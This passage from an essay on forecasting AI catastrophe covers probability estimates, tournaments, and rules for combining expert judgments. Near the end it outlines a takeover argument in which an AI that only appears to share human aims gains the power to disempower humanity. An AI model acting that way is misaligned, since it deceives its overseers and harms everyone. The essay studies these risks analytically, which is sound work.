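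This is useful for finding out where two people disagree, but the total is very sensitive to the individual estimates. Doubling each of the last three numbers would have given 7.4%, and halving them would have given 0.12%. A forecaster can also forget that the steps are connected. titotal recounts that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, and titotal suspects that Silver had overlooked how much success at one stage raises the chance of success at the next.

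A forecaster can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe therefore include a guess about how much people will do to prevent it. If a forecast is low because forecasters expect the government to act, it would be a mistake for the government to do nothing because of that forecast.

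### Personal judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster without past cases or a theory is only giving "feelings dressed up as numbers". Some of the best evidence for this comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, which titotal describes. When the institute asked for percentages, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

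At least one of those medians must be wildly wrong, but it is hard to tell which. The lightning example may have pulled people's answers down, or the request for a percentage may have pulled them up, since people rarely use percentages for very unlikely events. titotal also describes how people can inflate estimates by mistakenly treating their own ignorance as a reason to give a rare event a middling probability. For example, someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may feel that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so say 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

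Experts may be less suggestible than the graduates, although the effects described earlier show that wording influences AI researchers too. The Metaculus employee's best reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word readers could take to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion.

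Numbers also make mistakes easier to catch than phrases like "very unlikely" do, and the Metaculus reply contains an example. It describes someone who puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times the starting estimate.

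### What governments owe citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor add a political argument that would apply even to a fairly good forecaster. Someone who predicts the winner of a horse race doesn't have to explain the prediction, because people can ignore it, but citizens can't ignore a law based on a forecast. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain where it came from. The need for an explanation is greatest when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download would mainly affect the people and companies that benefit from open models.

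The demand for reasons is hard to object to, but a government can often meet it without a precise probability. For example, it could publish the evidence that a model helps people make weapons and let citizens judge whether that justifies a restriction. Reasonable people also reject the belief that AI is safe. If a company builds something that might kill people who never agreed to the risk, those people seem to deserve a justification too, and Narayanan and Kapoor say little about them.

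Several readers made the related objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that it is tiny. It is also unclear how Narayanan and Kapoor can know, as they claim, that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. One reader imagined learning from a reliable source that aliens would arrive in 20 years. There would be no reference class for this and hardly any theory, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

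Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is unequal. They think high estimates need the closest scrutiny because advocates are using them to support restrictions, and they would scrutinize low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to justify restricting freedom. This is a reasonable political view about who should have to prove what, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is low. The objection about uncertainty therefore succeeds against anyone who concludes from the unreliability of forecasts that AI is safe, but it does not show that the forecasts are reliable.

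### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasters who cannot explain their numbers might still earn trust by forecasting other things accurately. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) over many questions. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any such score can show who is good at forecasting extinction. Skill at forecasting elections might not carry over to AI, and nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2100 in time to use it.

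Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasting scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that they never go below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that being 95% sure the better forecaster comes out ahead would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

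Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters are answering different questions, so luck has a large effect on their scores. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, and most of the luck cancels out. By the same method, roughly 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and those probabilities are right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only about a 5% chance that none will. A record of exaggerating rare events could therefore be detected in principle, but this would require hundreds of questions that resemble extinction by AI closely enough for the record to be relevant.

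Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the errors mostly exaggerate the risk. People may become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and within the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate.

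The last of these is less of a distortion than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be one in a million or 10%. The best answer under the logarithmic score is the average, about 5%, which is also the credence this person should have in a single event, so the score has not led to exaggeration. The other suspected biases are plausible, but so are biases in the opposite direction, such as the tendency, mentioned by titotal, to assume that the future will be like the present.

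### The 2022 tournament

The organisers of the largest attempt to forecast extinction understood many of these difficulties. A few months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Despite these concerns, Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the word "superforecaster", helped to organise the tournament.

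The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked through four stages of deliberation, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Since nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The method had worked for forecasts about Covid-19 policies. The institute has since published the median forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that later forecasters can score well by staying close to them, and so appear to agree without having learned anything.

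The median expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave estimates too small to distinguish from zero on the institute's chart. The institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they were offered money for persuading others.

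Narayanan and Kapoor take this failure to converge to show that the forecasters were relying on the opinions they arrived with. In the forecasters' written explanations, they found no quantitative models of what would happen after someone built powerful AI, only speculation that anyone might engage in. One forecaster suggested that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The failure to converge does suggest that the available evidence was too weak to overcome people's starting points, but it doesn't show which starting point was better.

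### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The forecasts were also too low for three standard tests of language models.

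| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four outcomes all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as close to a single surprise. If they were independent, the experts' probability for the whole set would be about 65 times as high as the superforecasters'. On the olympiad alone, the experts' probability was a little under four times as high. This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, though they did not expect the result either.

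The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but machines captured only 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat extending the trend.

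The institute then compared each person's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-run risk. It found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate.

A track record was the best remaining reason to prefer one group's figures to the other's. Narayanan and Kapoor say that any weight we give the estimates should go to those of the superforecasters, since earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. In this tournament the superforecasters did not outperform the experts, and a person's accuracy did not indicate which estimate of extinction to trust. The experts' better forecasts for the olympiad do not show that their 3% estimate is right either.

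However, the null result is weak evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant. There were only 38 questions, and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Participants may also have been too similar in ability for a correlation to show up. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction.

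### Forecasts of AI progress since then

More recent forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had argued in early 2025 that AI might match people across most tasks by 2030, but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

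By Todd's account, superforecasters and the general public made the least accurate forecasts, and AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

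The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was generally too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI advances extremely quickly, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and mathematics, programming and revenue may all reflect the same underlying advance, so the list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

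The mistake has continued even as forecasting in general has improved. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", although some experts dispute that there is anything to explain.

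AI forecasters may also be worse at the questions that matter most for policy. A government wants to know what would happen if it restricted AI, compared with what would happen if it didn't. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, because governments may be more likely to restrict AI when it is already dangerous, which would make restrictions look harmful. The institute is testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game to check their causal forecasts. In the game, unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

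### Fast progress and danger

People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger, depending on why they thought it was small. Someone who was unworried because capable AI seemed a century away no longer has that reason. But the sceptics in the 2023 debate on AI risk already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. If they had been certain of this and changed none of their other views, their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would have risen only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

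The experts on the LEAP panel thought speed mattered much more. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who held both of these beliefs and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk at 6%. If news about progress then made them 90% sure it would be rapid, they would raise their estimate to about 9%, so their concern should increase by about half. But the increase comes entirely from the experts' belief that rapid progress is five times as dangerous, and no resolved question has tested that belief.

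Fast progress in AI leaves less time to make it safe and to write rules for it. It is also evidence against the sceptics' expectation that sweeping changes take a long time, at least for AI's abilities, though the lack of large economic effects so far supports that expectation. AI can improve quickly at mathematics without anyone learning much about whether it would try to take over or whether it would succeed.

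The Metaculus reply suggests that we should be slow to trust someone who is constantly surprised by AI progress and still says that AI is all hype. That is fair, since calling AI hype is partly a claim about its progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further ones, but they warn that it is easy to pick the wrong milestones. In 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

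### Separating stories from probabilities

To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, a forecaster has to imagine how it might happen and judge how likely that is, usually at the same time. A vivid story can then make the probability seem higher, and a disaster nobody has thought of gets no probability at all. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the two tasks to different people.

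The idea comes from terrorism insurance in the United States. A government programme asks insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specifies the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind. Nothing like this has ever happened in Atlanta, but the details are enough for insurers to make an estimate.

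For AI, one organisation would write a similarly detailed story of a disaster. A separate group with experience in insurance would estimate the disaster's probability and cost, and keep track of real incidents. The organisation would combine these estimates into an updated measure of the risk, publish it with the story, and start on a new story. Each round is meant to examine a possible disaster that nobody had imagined before.

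In the simplest model, the expected annual loss from a kind of disaster is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose one kind of AI-enabled attack would happen once in 200 years on average and cost $100 billion, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst with only a 40% chance of thinking of it without help would, on average, count $200 million of that. Across many kinds of disaster, such omissions could make the total risk look much too small.

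The separation could also correct errors in the other direction. Underwriters have no stake in a terrifying story that someone else wrote, so they can say that it would almost never happen. Carpenter and colleagues admit that this depends on the underwriters staying calm, and that one anxious group could still push an estimate above the threshold for a government ban. They also say that a government should not impose the harshest available rule simply because someone was able to write a story about the end of the world.

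The underwriters would still have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in their estimates of cost, but assume that these errors average to zero. If the underwriters all shared the same bias, further rounds would make a wrong answer look more precise. The model also treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack may well encourage others. The probability of a bomb at one street corner on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so underwriters have to decide what wider class of events each story represents. This brings back part of the reference-class problem.

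The proposal would do more to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification that citizens can inspect. A critic given only a figure of 3% has no reasoning to dispute. A published story might describe a terrorist who obtains a recipe for a nerve agent from an AI system, gets into a laboratory to make the agent, and releases it on the New York subway. A chemist could object that the second step is harder than described, and a security agency could see where to intervene, even if neither believed the underwriters' probability.

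## How to state and combine what experts do not know

A single credence does not show how much evidence it is based on, so experts need a way to state that as well. Anyone who consults several experts also needs a way to combine their answers. Several methods exist for each task, and the choice between them can change the final figure by a factor of ten.

### Four ways to state one expert's uncertainty

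Lohn's die, which has one star and two blanks visible and three sides hidden, is a simple case for comparing the methods. The most familiar method is to give a single probability. One of the three visible sides has a star, so Lohn gives 1/3 as a reasonable estimate for the next roll. Someone else might assume each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank, and so expect 1.5 stars on the hidden sides and 2.5 in all, which makes the chance 2.5/6, or about 0.42. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the hidden sides, and nobody could tell this from the numbers alone.

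A distribution over probabilities gives a weight to each value the chance might have. The hidden sides could have zero, one, two or three stars in total, so the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. One person might think these four values equally likely. Another might treat each hidden side as a separate coin toss, which makes each of the middle two values three times as likely as either extreme. Both distributions average 0.42. But if one hidden side turns out to have a star, the first person should raise the estimate to about 0.56 and the second to 0.5. A distribution therefore shows how far new evidence would move an estimate, which the single figure of 0.5 for Knight's urn did not.

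The drawback is that the weights are often guesswork too. Lohn objects that analysts usually impose a shape, such as a bell curve, that they cannot justify. A distribution also has to describe uncertainty about some fact. The number of stars on the die is such a fact, but it is less clear what it means to say that the probability of an AI catastrophe is "probably 5% but might be 20%". A forecaster who says this should explain what would make it 20%, such as advanced AI turning out to be very hard to control.

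An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities with no weights on the values inside it. For the die, the range is 1/6 to 4/6. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes such a range in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event happens. Someone might be willing to buy it for $1 or sell it for $10, but do neither at prices in between. Their probability is then 1% to 10%. The range shows that they have no grounds for choosing a value within it. But a range cannot represent a hunch that three more stars would be surprising, and one that honestly reflects what is known about a poorly understood danger may be too wide to be much use.

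The last method comes from evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the weight of evidence for a statement, and Plausibility is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. One side of the die certainly has a star, so the Belief is 1/6. Two sides certainly do not, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Lohn writes the evidence for, the evidence against and the ignorance as a triplet, [C, N, I], whose values must add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

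In evidence theory, unlike ordinary probability, a lack of evidence for something does not count as evidence against it. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The Belief in Mustard's guilt is 0.8, but the Belief in his innocence is 0, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right man. The Plausibility of his guilt is therefore 1.

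| Statement | For the die | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 1/3, or 0.42 on another assumption | A figure to bet with | How much evidence there is |
| Distribution | Weights on 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 and 4/6 | How the estimate would change with new evidence | Which weights are known and which are assumed |
| Imprecise probability | 1/6 to 4/6 | The lack of grounds for a single value | Which values in the range are more likely |
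| Belief and Plausibility | 1/6 and 4/6 | Separate weights for, against and unknown | A direct guide to betting |

The range and the triplet are not always interchangeable, although they look so here. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, treat Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper limits on a probability, but Lohn warns that this reading can fail when experts conflict. A set of probabilities can also express some states of knowledge that Beliefs and Plausibilities cannot. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives the case of an analyst who knows only that none of three possible outcomes has a probability above 1/2. To give each outcome a Plausibility of 1/2, the analyst would have to put a weight of 1/2 on the other two taken together. Doing this for all three pairs takes a total weight of 1.5, but only 1 is available.

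Both methods can also behave oddly when new information arrives. In a puzzle Pearl uses, one of three prisoners will be found guilty, each with probability 1/3. The first prisoner asks the jailer, who knows the verdict, to name one of the other two who is innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer can name either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. Depending on how the jailer would choose, the first prisoner's probability of being guilty after hearing either name could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Someone using ranges therefore goes from exactly 1/3 to a wide range without learning anything obviously relevant. The standard way of updating Beliefs raises the Belief that the first prisoner is guilty from 1/3 to exactly 1/2, whichever name the jailer gives, and gives no sign that anything is unknown.

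### Turning a triplet into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula p = C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. For the die, this gives 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3.

Two experts who know very different amounts can then report the same probability. Suppose a well-informed expert has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and a poorly informed one has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The formula gives 0.25 for both, since 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) is 0.25. But the well-informed expert's Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25, while the poorly informed expert's Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. A government might prepare for a known danger in response to the well-informed expert, and pay for research in response to the other.

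Lohn also shows that the two sides in the 2023 debate on AI risk, whose estimates were about 0.001 and 0.25, could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have disagreed only about how strong the case against catastrophe was and how much was unknown. Lohn doubts this happened, because the two groups also gave different weight to the arguments for catastrophe.

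The formula fails when there is no evidence against a catastrophe. If N is 0, p is C/C, which is 1 however weak the evidence for catastrophe. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] knows almost nothing, but the formula gives a catastrophe probability of 1. Moving 0.001 from ignorance to evidence against catastrophe would cut that probability to 0.5. Lohn suggests [0.25, 0, 0.75] as one possible meaning of the concerned group's 0.25, and the formula would turn this into 1 as well.

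This happens because the formula divides ignorance between the two outcomes in the same proportion as the evidence. (In symbols, C + I × C/(C + N) simplifies to C/(C + N).) That is reasonable for a die if its hidden sides are likely to resemble the visible ones, but much less so for a new technology, where the first bit of evidence may be a poor guide to the rest.

The obvious alternative is to split the ignorance evenly, so that p = C + I/2. This removes the sudden jump, since [0.001, 0, 0.999] and [0.001, 0.001, 0.998] both give about 0.5. In a footnote, Lohn compares ignorance to a starting probability of 0.5. That comparison fits the even split well, but it fits Lohn's own formula only if C and N measure how well each outcome explains the evidence, rather than being shares of a total.

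But an even split pulls every poorly understood risk towards 50%, so the poorly informed expert's 0.25 becomes 0.499. It can also raise the probability of catastrophe just because an analyst distrusts an expert. Lohn suggests that an analyst who considers an expert 30% reliable should multiply the evidence for and against catastrophe by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance, which turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. An even split then raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.41.

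Sentz and Ferson describe an engineer who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that one of three components caused a failure and knows nothing about the other two. Splitting the remainder evenly gives those two 0.35 each, which is very precise for someone who knows nothing about them. The result of an even split also depends on how someone lists the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about AI would give a catastrophe a probability of 1/2 if the list were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 2/3 if it were "AI takeover", "AI-made plague" and "neither".

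A better approach is to choose a starting estimate, b, on other grounds and use p = C + bI. Someone who thinks disasters of this size are rare might set b at 0.01. The poorly informed expert's probability would then be about 0.011, while the well-informed expert's would still be 0.25. People will disagree about b, but they would at least be openly debating the assumption that matters most when there is little evidence.

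### Averaging two forecasts

Suppose a minister wants to combine the two forecasts from the debate, 0.001 and 0.25, into a single figure. The result depends heavily on the choice of average. The arithmetic mean is about 0.126. Another common method is the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds here are 1/999 and 1/3. Their product is 1/2,997, and its square root is about 1/55. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.018, a seventh of the arithmetic mean.

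The arithmetic mean is right if one of the two experts is correct and the minister has no idea which. The probability is then equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.25, so the overall probability is the average of the two. The arithmetic mean also protects against an expert who is wildly overconfident. If one surveyor puts the chance that a house will collapse tonight at 50% and another puts it at one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds is about one in a million. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which is high enough that most people would sleep elsewhere.

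The case for the geometric mean of odds is that an extreme forecast may reflect real knowledge. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of some event at 10%, and an insider puts it at 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.3%. The geometric mean also did slightly better than the arithmetic mean on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122 (lower is better). But those questions were not about extinction, and small errors near zero hardly affect a Brier score.

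Another argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether the minister averages the experts' forecasts before or after they take new evidence into account. The arithmetic mean does not. Suppose both experts learn a fact that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. With the arithmetic mean, averaging first gives 59% and averaging afterwards gives 39%. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that the minister should now give more weight to the concerned expert, who would have given the new fact a higher probability. Adjusting the weights in this way gives 59% in either order.

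Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, show that the right average can depend on what the experts are reporting. In one of their examples, two people with the same initial beliefs know that a coin will be tossed twice. One sees only that the first toss is heads, and the other sees only that the second is tails. Together they know that the result is heads then tails. A geometric average of their probabilities for the four possible sequences gives that result a probability of 1, while an arithmetic average gives it 1/3. But if each person instead watches a separate, equally long run of tosses and reports only the chance of heads on the next one, the arithmetic mean is close to what they would get by combining their data. For example, if one expert had seen an event once in 1,000 trials and another had seen it 250 times in 1,000, the combined frequency would be 251 in 2,000, or about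 0.126.

AI experts have no such runs of trials, so this does not settle the minister's problem. Sometimes no average of people's probabilities gives the right answer. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look only at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50% chance of winning, so any average is also 50%. But a player holding the king would have said 0%, so neither of them has it, and the third player is certain to win. The minister would learn more by asking the experts what they know than by finding a better way to average their conclusions. Pettigrew and Weisberg make the same point about the two coin tosses, since people can more easily say what they saw than state a probability for every sequence.

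### Combining separate evidence

An average of forecasts always falls between the lowest and the highest. But if two doctors independently find different signs of the same disease, the patient should be more worried than either sign alone would justify. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule are meant for cases like this, where each source adds new evidence.

Lohn applies both rules to two hypothetical experts with the triplets [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Both rules multiply each part of one triplet by each part of the other. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining weight, 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29, is for cases where they contradict each other.

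Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left. Dividing 0.03 and 0.68 by 0.71 gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.042 under Dempster's rule and 0.32 under Yager's. Splitting the ignorance in Yager's result evenly between the two outcomes gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.175, which is the arithmetic mean of 0.15 and 0.2. An even split always gives the mean when neither expert admits any ignorance.

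Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% into 4% because it treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so both experts count as having found evidence against catastrophe. If both had started at 1% and separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, ordinary probability theory would give a combined figure of about 81%. Anyone who applies the rule to published estimates of AI risk should know that the same two forecasts can support either figure, depending on where the experts began.

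The result also depends on what the experts mean by the remaining probability. If the 85% and 80% represent ignorance rather than evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], and both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. If the analyst instead treats the 85% and 80% as evidence against catastrophe but considers each expert only 30% reliable, Dempster's rule gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] and Yager's gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. The rules nearly agree because giving the experts less weight leaves little conflict between them.

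Both rules multiply the experts' numbers, which is valid only if their evidence is independent. Suppose ten people each have the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] after reading the same article. The Belief should stay at 0.2 because there is only one piece of evidence. Either rule would raise it to 0.89, because it would calculate the chance that all ten pieces of evidence are worthless as 0.8^10, or about 0.11. According to *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Dempster himself stressed how vague the idea of independence is in practice.

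This is a serious problem for AI risk, where experts read many of the same papers and often know one another's estimates. For experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which extends the geometric mean to triplets. Applied to the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their triplets. Pooling ten identical triplets gives the same triplet back. But real experts share only some of their evidence, so neither multiplying nor averaging is quite right.

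The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose example Sentz and Ferson retell. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also allows a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by itself. The combined Belief in a tumour is therefore 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.0001 and counts the conflict as ignorance.

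Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the way Zadeh set up the case, and *Zadeh Example* gets a realistic answer from the rule by modelling the case differently. The defence has some force, because each doctor has given the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both are right about that, the patient must have a tumour. If we instead allow a 1% chance that each doctor is unreliable, the rule gives meningitis and concussion a Belief of about 0.49 each, and the tumour about 0.015.

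Zadeh's example is still a good warning, because experts do say zero when they mean "hardly any chance". Some participants in the 2022 tournament gave extinction by AI a probability of exactly zero. A single zero would make the combined probability zero under Dempster's rule or the geometric mean of odds, however high the other estimates were.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Combining estimates becomes harder when forecasters divide a catastrophe into steps and are unsure about each one. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, examines a six-step argument that starts by assuming someone has built AI with general human-level abilities. There must be strong incentives to use such systems, and it must be much harder to build ones that share human aims than ones that only appear to. An AI that nobody has deliberately told to cause a catastrophe must then get the chance to do great damage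 and gain enough power to permanently disempower nearly everyone. Finally, this disempowerment must count as an existential catastrophe.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave 18.7%. Bates then randomly picked one answer to each question, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%.

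A simpler case shows why the results are so lopsided. Suppose the chance of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so that it averages 50%. With two steps, the possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is 25%, but their median is 9%. With six steps, the mean is about 1.6% and the median is 0.07%. One low probability keeps the whole product low, because the others cannot be higher than 100%.

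Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Several readers objected that 1.6% is the wrong summary of the simulated results. If those results are the risks in equally likely possible worlds, the overall probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, which is just under 10%. Much of that comes from the rare worlds where the risk is very high. The readers are right, and it would be a mistake to use 1.6% to decide how much to spend on prevention.

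Part of the difference between 18.7% and 10% comes from the choice of average. Bates used the geometric mean of odds for each step before multiplying. Ordinary averages would have given a product of about 9.7%.

The spread can still affect what to do. In a reply to readers, Bates imagines someone who buys a house with a 10% chance of an electrical fire each year. A builder then mentions that one local electrician did terrible work. Houses this electrician wired have a 50% chance of fire each year, and other houses have a 1% chance. The buyer's overall risk may still be 10%, but it is now worth finding out who did the wiring. Bates similarly wants funders to spend more on learning whether AI is a high or a low risk, especially whether people could contain an AI trying to take over.

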